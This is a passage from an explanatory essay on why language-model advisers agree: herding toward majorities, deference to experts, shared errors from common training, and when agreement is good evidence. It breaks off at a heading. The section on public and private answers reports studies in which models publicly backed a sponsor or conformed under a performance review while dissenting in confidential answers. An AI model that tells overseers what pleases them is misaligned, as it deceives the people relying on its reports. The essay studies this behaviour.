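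The comparison with people is only qualitative. Music Lab's participants listened to the songs, decided how many to sample and chose what to download, whereas the agents read lyrics, sampled a set number of songs and made recommendations. When Hashemi and colleagues raised that number from four to 12, influence had less effect, though the main patterns remained.

Taste in songs has no correct answer, so the experiment cannot show that copying made the recommendations worse. Some copying may have been sensible, because the agents were recommending songs to others and the counts were some evidence of what others liked. That evidence weakens once most of the counts come from agents who were following the counts. Arghal, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Steering the Herd* that the public belief stops changing in an informational cascade. The song counts, by contrast, kept rising, so a listener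 who took each recommendation as a separate judgment would have grown increasingly confident. A reputational motive is unlikely, because the prompts mentioned neither a judge nor a reward for agreeing.

### Factual questions and a wrong majority

With factual questions, researchers can see when copying leads a model into error. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model first answered alone, then answered again after reading that other models had chosen a different answer. The researchers scripted these other answers. The table shows how often a model gave up a correct answer for the wrong one it had seen, on a broad multiple-choice exam (MMLU), a set of hard science questions (GPQA) and a set of short factual questions with no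 options to choose from (SimpleQA):

| Answers the model saw | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct dissenter | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four identical wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four, expressed with great certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four, each with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

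Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses, which a model should give up easily. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that a model had kept when a single adviser contradicted it. Four wrong advisers still overturned 14.7% of these answers on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Much of this copying looks like an attempt to weigh evidence. Models copied more on subjects they knew less about, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and copying across the 57 MMLU subjects. Adding brief reasons made the wrong answer slightly more persuasive, while expressing certainty made it less persuasive. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) also found that each model copied most on the tasks it found hardest. The six models that solved at least 70% of the tasks on their own followed a wrong group 10.4% of the time. People did so 32% of the time in Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in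 which a unanimous group misjudged the length of a line.

These results cannot show whether the models copied too much, because the scripted advisers were wrong on every question in the table and the models had no way to know how accurate they were. A model that treated them as four independent advisers, each right 75% of the time, should have switched on nearly every question. When the scripted advisers were all right and the model had been wrong, the model adopted the correct answer 59.6% of the time on MMLU, 70.0% on GPQA and 94.3% on SimpleQA.

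### Copying an answer that nobody gave

Larger majorities usually have more influence. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), an early test of conformity in language models, Llama3-70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the number of other agents who agreed dropped from six to three. But a prompt that reports six agreeing advisers also repeats their answer six times, and repetition alone may sway a model.

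Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, separated the two. They asked a question, inserted six lines that all asserted the same wrong answer, and asked again. In one version the lines named no source at all. The table shows how often six small open-weight models abandoned a correct answer, averaged over seven sets of questions:

| Text inserted before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
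|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| "The answer is X", with no source | 66.5% |
| The same, from numbered persons | 57.4% |
| The same, from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Most of the effect occurred without an adviser. Attributing the answer to numbered persons reduced the effect, and attributing it to an expert panel added only 13 points to the effect of the unattributed text. The answer did have to be an existing option, since asserting a nonexistent one overturned only 15.2% of correct answers. Hu and Qu also found that repeating one line could be more persuasive than attributing the answer to several speakers.

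Whenever Hussain and Nielbo presented the wrong answer, they attributed it to other models, so repetition may explain part of their larger groups' influence. But Hu and Qu's models had only 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and more capable models may respond differently. For small models like Hu and Qu's, agreement after a discussion may reflect how often an answer appeared in the text more than how many advisers reached it.

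### Deference to human experts and to other models

If models weigh evidence, who gave an answer should affect how much they rely on it. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three sets. Before answering, a model read that one, three, five or nine sources had all given the same answer. The prompt described the sources as friends, experts or other language models. The researchers decided at random whether the sources were right, so each kind of source was right half the time.

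Experts had far more influence. The table shows how often models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had given it:

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgments | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. The percentages include questions that a model would have got wrong without advice. On reading comprehension, the models were wrong 10–12% of the time with no advice, so advice from nine other models raised the error rate by only a few percentage points.

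In a second experiment, the models received opposite answers from one human and one language model. They seldom changed the answer they had given without advice. When the human was an expert, they changed about 7% of their answers on the two factual sets and 13% on moral judgments. Of those changes, 91% favoured the expert on reading comprehension, 95% on reasoning and 81% on moral judgments. When the human was a friend, only 40%, 38% and 28% of changes favoured the human, and the rest favoured the other language model. The odds that a change favoured the human were about 14 times as high when the human was an expert.

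The sources' accuracy in the experiment did not warrant any of this deference, because they were right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, which makes their answers uninformative. But each prompt covered a single question and gave no track record, so a model could judge a source only by its label, and in ordinary life an expert's answer usually deserves more weight than a friend's.

The size of the shift better shows how reasonable the deference was. For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj could measure how each answer's probability changed on the reading questions. Nine experts who gave the wrong answer moved the log-odds towards it by 7.97 on average, while nine other models moved them by 3.70. If the model's probabilities measured its beliefs, the first shift would be correct for nine independent experts who were each right 71% of the time, and the second for nine independent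 models that were each right 60% of the time. Neither accuracy is implausible. But if all nine experts had relied on one source, the correct shift would have been only about 0.89. Deference to a unanimous panel is therefore warranted only if its members are accurate enough and reached their answers separately.

Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that the models have learned to treat expertise as strong evidence or to follow cues about whom to defer to. Nothing in their prompts implied that anyone would judge the models by the majority view.

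### Public and private answers

A test for a reputational motive has to keep a model's information fixed and vary what the model is told about its audience. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. Its prompts placed a model in a meeting of 20 people who had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple. They gave the model a private preference for one fruit and stated that several colleagues preferred the other. One version described a secret ballot, and another described a named ballot that everyone could see.

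When four colleagues disagreed with the model, four of the six models switched to the colleagues' choice more often if the ballot was public. The researchers then compared two named ballots, one that would count in the model's "performance review" and one that would not. Five of the six models conformed more when the vote counted. Naming the ballot hardly affected GPT-5.1's choices, but counting the vote in the review affected them strongly. The colleagues' opinions were the same within each comparison, so the extra conformity cannot come from anything the model learned about the fruit.

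The experiment shows that expecting to be judged can make some models conform, but it does not show that they want to look competent. The models were not told whether the review would reward agreement or independence, and a wish to get along with colleagues would have the same effect. The choice of fruit also has no correct answer, so a model that conforms is suppressing a preference rather than evidence about a fact.

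A larger study, *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues, 2026), assigned ten models roles in a promotion decision, a political endorsement and the submission of a manuscript. At each turn, a model gave a public answer and a confidential one, with the same information. The two answers conflicted in about 3% of turns under ordinary conditions, and in 40% when the prompt gave the model's role something to lose by disagreeing openly or something to gain by agreeing, for example because the other party was a sponsor. This condition had two versions, one referring to past dealings and the other to future dealings, and results differed widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6's answers conflicted in 9% of turns in both versions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's conflicted in 92% and 91% respectively.

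In one confidential answer, a model wrote that it had agreed publicly in order to "honor my sponsor's influence", although it thought the evidence for a promotion was insufficient. This is closer to Prendergast's yes men than to reputational herding, since the model was accommodating a powerful individual. The models may also have been playing their roles well, because a junior colleague might be expected to behave this way. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the confidential answers as a model's true beliefs.

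Mentioning an audience can also change a model's style, even when there is no evidence that it changes the answer. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026), models elaborated more when they had an audience and used a more varied vocabulary under monitoring.

On questions with correct answers, there is less evidence that models publicly copy answers they privately reject. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked models for a public statement and, separately, for an answer that nobody else would see. In a follow-up with four models, only GPT-4o mini's public and private answers differed. Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, found that models gave a false answer more often in private than in public. In their discussions, three agents kept asserting a false answer to seven ordinary ones. The ordinary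 agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in 19.7%. Agents that still gave the true answer in private publicly endorsed the false one in 2.3% of turns.

These agents seem to have been persuaded, or swayed by repetition, without trying to please anyone. But the three attackers were a minority, so an agent that wanted to match the majority had little reason to endorse their claim. Agents could also say nothing about the claim, which makes public endorsement look rarer than it would if each had to vote.

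*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for signs of a suppressed opinion in models' internal activity, using questions that require an intermediate fact. In three of the four models tested, agents that gave in to the majority still represented the fact behind their original answer. They also represented the fact behind the majority's answer, so the result does not show which answer they believed.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) used cases in which private and public evidence cancelled out, so a model that only weighed the evidence would have no preference. Models favoured their private evidence in a medical task but the public evidence in a more uncertain legal one. The legal result may reflect conformity to the group, but models would also behave this way if they overestimated the strength of the public evidence.

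None of these experiments tested reputational herding directly. A direct test would combine their features by giving a model evidence against the majority on a question with a known answer, and varying only whether the model is told that its judge will know the answer or will have only the other answers to go by. If the model agreed with the majority more often when the judge would not know the answer, neither the evidence nor a general habit of deference could explain the difference.

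### Collecting answers before showing any

Whatever the reason for copying, a listener can prevent it by collecting every adviser's answer before showing any adviser the others' answers. This is easy with language models, because the listener can ask each one the same question in a separate conversation. Asking a model to give its own answer first is not enough if the listener keeps only its final answer. When Hu and Qu's models abandoned their first answers, they could still see them.

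Telling models to resist pressure is a poor solution because it can also make them reject valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of prompting a model to answer more independently. The strongest published method, Reflection, helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers when a group was wrong, but made them 15.3 points less likely to accept a correction when the group was right. Asking models to reason step by step helped them keep 7.2 points more of their correct answers and made them 9.6 points more likely to accept a correction, but only in subjects such as mathematics and physics where they could often work out the answer themselves.

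Keeping advisers apart also prevents them from correcting one another, which matters most when each holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose four advisers must choose between suppliers X and Y. All four have read a report that makes X three times as likely as Y to be the better choice. Each also has a separate piece of evidence, independent of the others', that favours Y by 2 to 1. Working alone, each adviser finds that the odds favour X by 3 to 2, so all four honestly recommend X. If they pooled their evidence, the odds would favour Y by 16 to 3, an 84% chance that Y is better.

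Discussion can solve this problem if advisers voice their disagreement. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, an agent whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer with probability c. If it does, it adopts that answer as its own with probability a. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see dissent, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them towards the truth. When almost everyone is wrong, each round of discussion multiplies the share of agents who privately hold the correct answer by

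1 − ca + (1−c)γ

The correct minority therefore grows only if c, how often agents hide their disagreement, is below γ/(γ + a). With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the threshold is about 55%. If agents hide their disagreement 30% of the time, the correct minority grows by 27% a round at first. If they hide it 70% of the time, the minority shrinks by 17%.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the theoretical model with nine language models on tasks that split the evidence between agents. As predicted, discussion helped less the further the rate of hidden disagreement rose above a team's threshold. The same pattern appeared on two of three other question sets. Instructing agents to answer honestly reduced hidden disagreement, while instructing them to value cohesion increased it.

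Turning off step-by-step reasoning made discussion more useful in these tasks. Reasoning models hid their disagreement less often, but they were more likely to adopt the majority's answer in private, and they tended to share only evidence that supported their own choice. This seems to conflict with Hussain and Nielbo's result, perhaps because their models could sometimes work out the answer alone, while most agents in the split-evidence tasks needed facts that only other agents had.

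A listener can avoid much of the loss by asking each adviser for evidence as well as an answer, recording both, and only then letting the advisers confer. In the supplier example, the first round would produce four votes for X and four different reasons to prefer Y. The record would also show whether a later consensus had any support at the start. In *Phantom Consensus* (2026), ambiguous public comments led agents to abandon reliable private judgments and converge on outcomes that the group had not privately supported. But separate first answers cannot protect a listener from errors that the models already had in common.

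## Monoculture: the same errors without copying

In a monoculture, models share errors because their developers built them alike, not because the models are trying to agree. They may all report their signals faithfully and still make the same error, because those signals are wrong in the same way. An adviser who herds, by contrast, has a useful signal and hides it.

### Where shared errors come from

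Developers train language models on much of the same public text, so a mistake that many websites repeat can reach all of them. Gaps in the data have a similar effect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses several models that learn from one sample. Suppose that one case in a thousand is of an unusual kind, and that a training set contains 1,000 cases chosen at random. The chance that the set includes no unusual case is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. Two models trained on the same set would therefore share this blind spot 37% of the time, compared with 14% for two models trained on separately drawn sets. Retraining on the same set cannot supply the missing case, but it does help with errors that come from random choices during training, because those differ from one run to the next.

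Models also learn from other models. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the documented origins of four language-model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. Some of the training data for one model, DR Tulu, traces back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another system. The developers of Olmo 3 used a Qwen model both to write training examples and to judge answers. Developers did not know about some of the dependencies, and the true number is probably higher because the count covers only what they have disclosed. This differs from copying because one model influences another during training, before anyone asks the question.

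Similar training methods and feedback may also cause models to share errors, since raters with a shared prejudice can pass it on to several models. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) found significant dependence among 18 models from six families and named common data, training on other models' answers, and similar alignment methods as possible reasons. Researchers have done little to separate these possible causes. In one small test, Hossain and colleagues trained three open models on about 200 human preferences, and the average correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Much more preference training might have a different effect.

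### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that people can be worse off sharing a tool even when it is more accurate than what each of them used before. In their model, two firms each want to hire one applicant. A firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluators or use an algorithm, which gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

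Suppose there are three applicants, one strong and two equally weak. A firm's own evaluators rank the strong applicant first 55% of the time, second 22.5% of the time and third 22.5% of the time. The algorithm does better, with 62%, 19% and 19%. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the strong applicant:

| | Rival uses its own evaluators | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluators | 42.4% | 40.1% |
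| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.1% | 40.5% |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 40.5% chance of hiring the strong applicant, compared with 42.4% if both rely on their own evaluators. The chance that either firm hires that applicant falls from 84.8% to 81%.

The loss comes from the second firm's choice. If the algorithm has wrongly put a weak applicant first, the next applicant on the list is the strong one only half the time. The second firm's own evaluators would choose the strong applicant over the remaining weak one 66% of the time. Similarly, a second opinion from a system that makes the same errors as the first cannot correct them.

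Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that the effect can occur under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice must still be better on average than its second choice. A firm that chooses second must also do better when its rival has used a less accurate ranking. Some standard models of ranking errors satisfy both conditions, but in another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

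The losses in their numerical examples are also modest: about 4% in one case and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm in another. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, in a more general version of the model, firms acting in their own interest achieve at least half of the best possible total. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared tool can match or beat a variety of tools if it pools their separate estimates. Sharing a tool does harm when it replaces several sources of information with one.

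### Wrong answers in common

Different language models would be separate sources of information if they made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether they do on three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards, run by Hugging Face and by Stanford's Helm project, on which models answer multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. Agreement on correct answers therefore did not count.

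For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand and measured how strongly the models' differences from these ratings correlated with each other.

| | Hugging Face | Helm | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| Questions or ratings per model | 12,032 | 14,042 | 1,800 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% | – |
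| Expected if wrong models chose at random | 13% | 33% | – |
| Change if both models come from one company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Change if both share a base architecture | +7.6 points | – | – |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.5 points | +0.09 |

The last three rows come from regressions that estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. For résumés, these rows show changes in the correlation, which was about 0.65 for two average models from different companies.

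Sharing a company or an architecture made models more alike, but most of the agreement remained when they shared neither. On Helm, when two models came from different companies and each was one standard deviation more accurate than average, they gave the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed. This may be because developers of the best models are converging on the same data and methods. It may also be because accurate models miss only the questions with one especially plausible wrong option. The chance figures in the table don't account for some wrong options being more plausible than others, so they make the agreement look more surprising than it is.

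Tempting wrong options are a less convincing explanation for the agreement between Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. The two models chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

They also used the résumé ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so this figure alone does not show that the models were wrong. In a fuller simulation, in which firms competed for applicants, firms that all used the same randomly chosen model were the least likely to hire the people human raters had scored highest. Firms did best when each used a recent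 model from a different company. These models agreed more than randomly chosen ones, but their accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

### When one model grades another

Shared errors distort test scores when developers use one model's answers to mark another's. Suppose that model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. Both are right on 65 questions, A alone on 15, B alone on 5 and neither on 15. They give the same wrong answer to 9 of the 15 questions they both miss. If A's answers are used to mark B, B receives credit for 65 correct answers and 9 wrong ones, so it scores 74 instead of 70. If B's answers are used to mark A, A also scores 74, which is 6 points too low.

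Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A judge of this kind measures similarity to its own answers, so a high score may mean only that the two models make the same mistakes. Checking the judge against some questions with known answers would show how large the distortion is, but Kim and colleagues recommend a separate check for each pair of judge and model because the distortion varies.

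### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors still overlap. In September 2026 Hossain and colleagues reported results for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which had to pick the better of two answers in 400 comparisons. The three were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This makes them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges by the formula for the effective number of advisers. Open models in the same study were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.20. Adjusting for the difficulty of each comparison hardly changed the correlation between leading models.

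Larger panels show the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those. If their errors had been independent, they would almost never have all given the same wrong answer.

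*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only about 2%. A listener who knows how often two models fail together may therefore still underestimate how often all of them do.

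Question format also affected how often every model failed. When the models could choose from a list of options, at least one answered each of 79 graduate-level science questions correctly. When they had to supply their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of the questions. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often users who ask open questions get a wrong answer from every chatbot.

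Models can also appear to share an error because a test question is flawed. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all gave wrong answers to the same six of 46 questions, and lists flawed questions and shared misconceptions as possible explanations.

### Forecasts with correlated errors

Forecasting questions have no answer key at the time someone asks them. In May 2026 Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. Each model gave a probability, and Spiro subtracted the outcome, 1 for yes and 0 for no, to get its error. The correlations between pairs of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. The effective number is

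3 / (1 + 2 × 0.771) ≈ 1.18

Averaging the three forecasts helps a listener little more than using one. Spiro gives a figure of about 1.3, which is the formula's result for an unlimited number of such models.

The events took place between 2019 and 2025, so the models could have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with more than 95% confidence. Without these, the mean correlation was 0.78. This check would miss outcomes that only one model had learned, but such cases would tend to make the models' errors look less alike.

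A more serious difficulty is that surprising outcomes produce correlated errors even among forecasters who share no flaw. Suppose that every event on a list has a 30% chance of happening, and two forecasters' estimates scatter independently around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcomes have a variance of 0.21 and each forecaster's scatter adds 0.01, so the two forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.22, or about 0.95. The figure of 1.18 therefore correctly describes how little averaging helps, but it does not measure how much of the problem comes from similarities in how the models were built.

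Other results suggest the models did share some avoidable errors. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The average squared error was 0.084 for the Metaculus community's forecasts and 0.161 for the best model, so much of what the models got wrong could have been predicted. However, Metaculus forecasters could follow the news, while the models received only the question and some background.

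Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the community's forecasts later moved towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But the community's forecasts also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, they moved 0.2 points towards the models' forecasts for every 10 points of initial difference, which was not significantly different from zero.

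The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when people had access to the original ChatGPT but not to the later models that Spiro used. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so less experienced people might be more easily influenced.

Spiro suggests that the models instead learned their biases from human writing. Before ChatGPT, people on Metaculus tended to be most overoptimistic about the same topics as the models. The correlation was 0.87, but it covered only five topics, too few to establish this explanation, and it disappeared in later questions. If the explanation is right, a chatbot that agrees with a human expert may be repeating an error that both took from the same publications.

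### Why better incentives would leave the errors in place

Remedies for herding and sycophancy, such as checking answers or hiding the listener's opinion, encourage an adviser to report its signal but do not improve the signal. Suppose two models have learned from the same outdated guideline, which lists a drug as safe. Both will give that answer however strongly the listener rewards accuracy, because their evidence supports it.

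The correlations above arose in conditions that gave the models little reason to conform. Spiro's prompt asked for a number and didn't mention a user's opinion or another forecaster. Kohli varied the wording of the prompt and the randomness of the models' answers, and had them reason step by step, but the panel was still worth only about two judges. Neither study varied rewards, so this evidence is indirect.

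A test of the models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open models judge whether statements were true or false. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to make this judgment from each model's internal activity. If the models had represented the truth internally but given conventional answers, the probes' errors should have been less correlated than the errors in the written answers. The correlation was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written answers. Pairs of probes accepted the same false statement 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers, but only because the probes were more accurate. A probe is an imperfect guide to what a model represents, so this result does not prove that the written answers were sincere.

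Changing the incentives during training could produce models with different errors, if each model received different feedback. A listener can also change the signals themselves by supplying new evidence when asking, for example by giving each model different documents to read.

### What a variety of models can and cannot do

Choosing models from different companies often does little to prevent shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families.

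Even a real fall in correlation may do less than a listener expects. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1−p₁) × p₂(1−p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the chance that both accept a given false claim from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using models that accept only 15% would lower that chance to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found that, with one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by 0.10, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

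Weaker models' errors may be more independent, but they are also more frequent. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the share of correct majority decisions rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own, at 93.3%. Variety is more useful among models of similar quality. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that combining answers from three different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best one by 2.7 percentage points on average, though the gain was smaller and not significant in mathematics.

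A better way to choose such models may be to compare how they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well two models' responses compress together. Responses that share more patterns compress to a smaller size. After correcting for length and the mix of characters, they used this measure to pick groups of five from 38 models. The groups with the most varied responses gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. The measure doesn't require questions with known answers, so a listener could use it before relying on a panel.

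Consulting a variety of models does not show a listener which one to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so when only a minority was right, the majority often agreed on one wrong answer. When every model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help, and the listener needs evidence that none of the models has used or a way to check the answer directly.

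## Honest convergence: agreement that is good evidence

Competent advisers should often agree. If two advisers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they will agree 82% of the time, and 99% of the answers they agree on will be right. A listener who distrusted all agreement would therefore discard some of the best evidence. But it is hard to tell this kind of agreement from shared error, and to judge how much weight it deserves when the advisers have relied on the same material.

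### Honesty, accuracy and independence

Advisers converge honestly if they agree, each truthfully reports what their evidence supports, and that evidence is good, meaning that it would probably have supported a different answer if the truth had been different. Good evidence can still mislead by chance. A careful trial of a useless drug will occasionally suggest that the drug works, and experts who then recommend it have converged honestly on a false answer.

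The definition does not require independence. Honesty is a relation between an adviser's report and their evidence, accuracy is a relation between reports and the truth, and independence is a relation between different advisers' reports once the state is fixed. An adviser may have any one of these without the others:

- Honesty alone: Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, imagines framing a butler so skilfully that everyone else reasonably believes the butler is guilty. These people are sincere, but they are wrong, and they are all wrong for the same reason. The person who planted the evidence should give their agreement no weight.
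- Accuracy alone: a student who secretly copies from the best student in the class, and presents the answers as their own work, is usually right.
- Independence alone: an adviser who tosses a coin in private and calls the result a considered opinion has errors unrelated to anyone else's.

### Experts who have all read the same study

Suppose a listener thinks a drug has a 50% chance of working, and several experts have read the only trial, which found a benefit. A sound trial would find a benefit 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 16, which raises the listener's belief to 94%. A flawed trial, such as one that lost track of the patients who got worse, might find a benefit 80% of the time whether or not the drug works. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so the listener's belief should stay at 50%.

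The experts may report the result truthfully whether the trial is sound or flawed, but their agreement is honest convergence only if the trial is sound. If it is flawed, the evidence itself is bad, even though nobody has herded, flattered or copied. If the experts only pass on the result, and the listener thinks the trial is equally likely to be sound or flawed, the listener's belief should rise to 65%, however many experts report it.

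Experts usually do more than pass on results. Kelly gives two reasons to take other people's opinions into account. They may have evidence that the listener lacks, and even when everyone has the same evidence, their reading of it is a check on the listener's own. Suppose each expert has an independent 50% chance of noticing the flaw if there is one, and would then refuse to endorse the trial:

| Experts who have checked and endorsed the trial | Warranted belief that the drug works |
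|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 10 | 94% |

Endorsements from more experts make it more likely that the trial is sound, but they cannot raise belief above 94%, the level that a trial known to be sound would justify. If nobody in the field has learned to notice the flaw, even ten endorsements leave belief at 65%.

### Does a dependent adviser add evidence?

Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that rests entirely on someone else's adds any evidence. The traditional view is that it adds none. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* quotes Adam Elga, who considers this "completely uncontroversial", and an earlier remark by Kelly that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". In *Consensus Gentium*, Kelly gives the example of ten people who all answer "138" to a mathematics problem. If they worked separately, 138 is very probably right, because ten people are unlikely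 to make the same mistake. If nine of them copied from the tenth, the copying explains their agreement whether or not the answer is right, and the nine copies add no evidence.

In 2013 Jennifer Lackey rejected the traditional answer. Barnett explains her argument with a logic exam in which one student, Chad, takes his answer from another, Beth:

1. The principle that dependent opinions add nothing should apply to peers, people with equally good evidence and equally good reasoning. Otherwise differences in competence would confuse the issue.
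2. Chad relies on Beth either critically or blindly.
3. If he relies on her critically, he has checked either her answer or her general reliability, so his agreement adds support.
4. If he relies on her blindly, he is reasoning badly and is not her peer, so the principle does not apply to him.
5. The principle is therefore either false or unnecessary in every case that involves peers.

Barnett accepts that Chad's agreement in step 3 can add support, but only if someone who knew how Chad works and saw Beth's answer could not have been certain that he would agree. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad catches half her mistakes and never spoils a correct answer. They agree on a correct answer 10 times in 12 and on a wrong one once in 12, so his agreement raises a listener's confidence in her answer from 83% to 91%. A student as accurate as Beth who worked independently would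 raise it to 96%. If Chad looks over Beth's answers but never changes them, it stays at 83%. If he has instead checked that Beth is generally reliable, his good opinion of her is evidence, but a listener who already knows that opinion learns nothing more from his copying her answer.

Step 4 depends on what makes two people peers. Lackey uses the word for people who are equally rational. Elga prefers a standard of accuracy, which makes a blind copier a peer of the person copied, although the copy adds no evidence for anyone who has seen the original.

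Barnett's main counterexample avoids this disagreement. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by the way they strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and never misapplied. Dawn uses head movements, which are equally reliable. If the millions judge a chicken to be male and Dawn judges it to be female, a listener should consider male and female equally likely. All of these people are rational and equally accurate, and they may never have met. But the millions count as one adviser, because anyone who knew their method could have predicted all their answers from the first.

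The example is a strong objection to step 5, and it also applies to language models that make identical errors without any contact. But Lackey is right that relying on someone else does not always make an opinion worthless. Alves and Posselt illustrate her view of partial dependence in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* with two experts who separately form the same belief after reading one new book. Together, the experts give a listener more reason to accept the belief than either would alone, because each used their own expertise to judge the book. As in the drug trial, the second expert adds support because they might have rejected the book if it had been wrong.

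### A model trained on the experts' own writing

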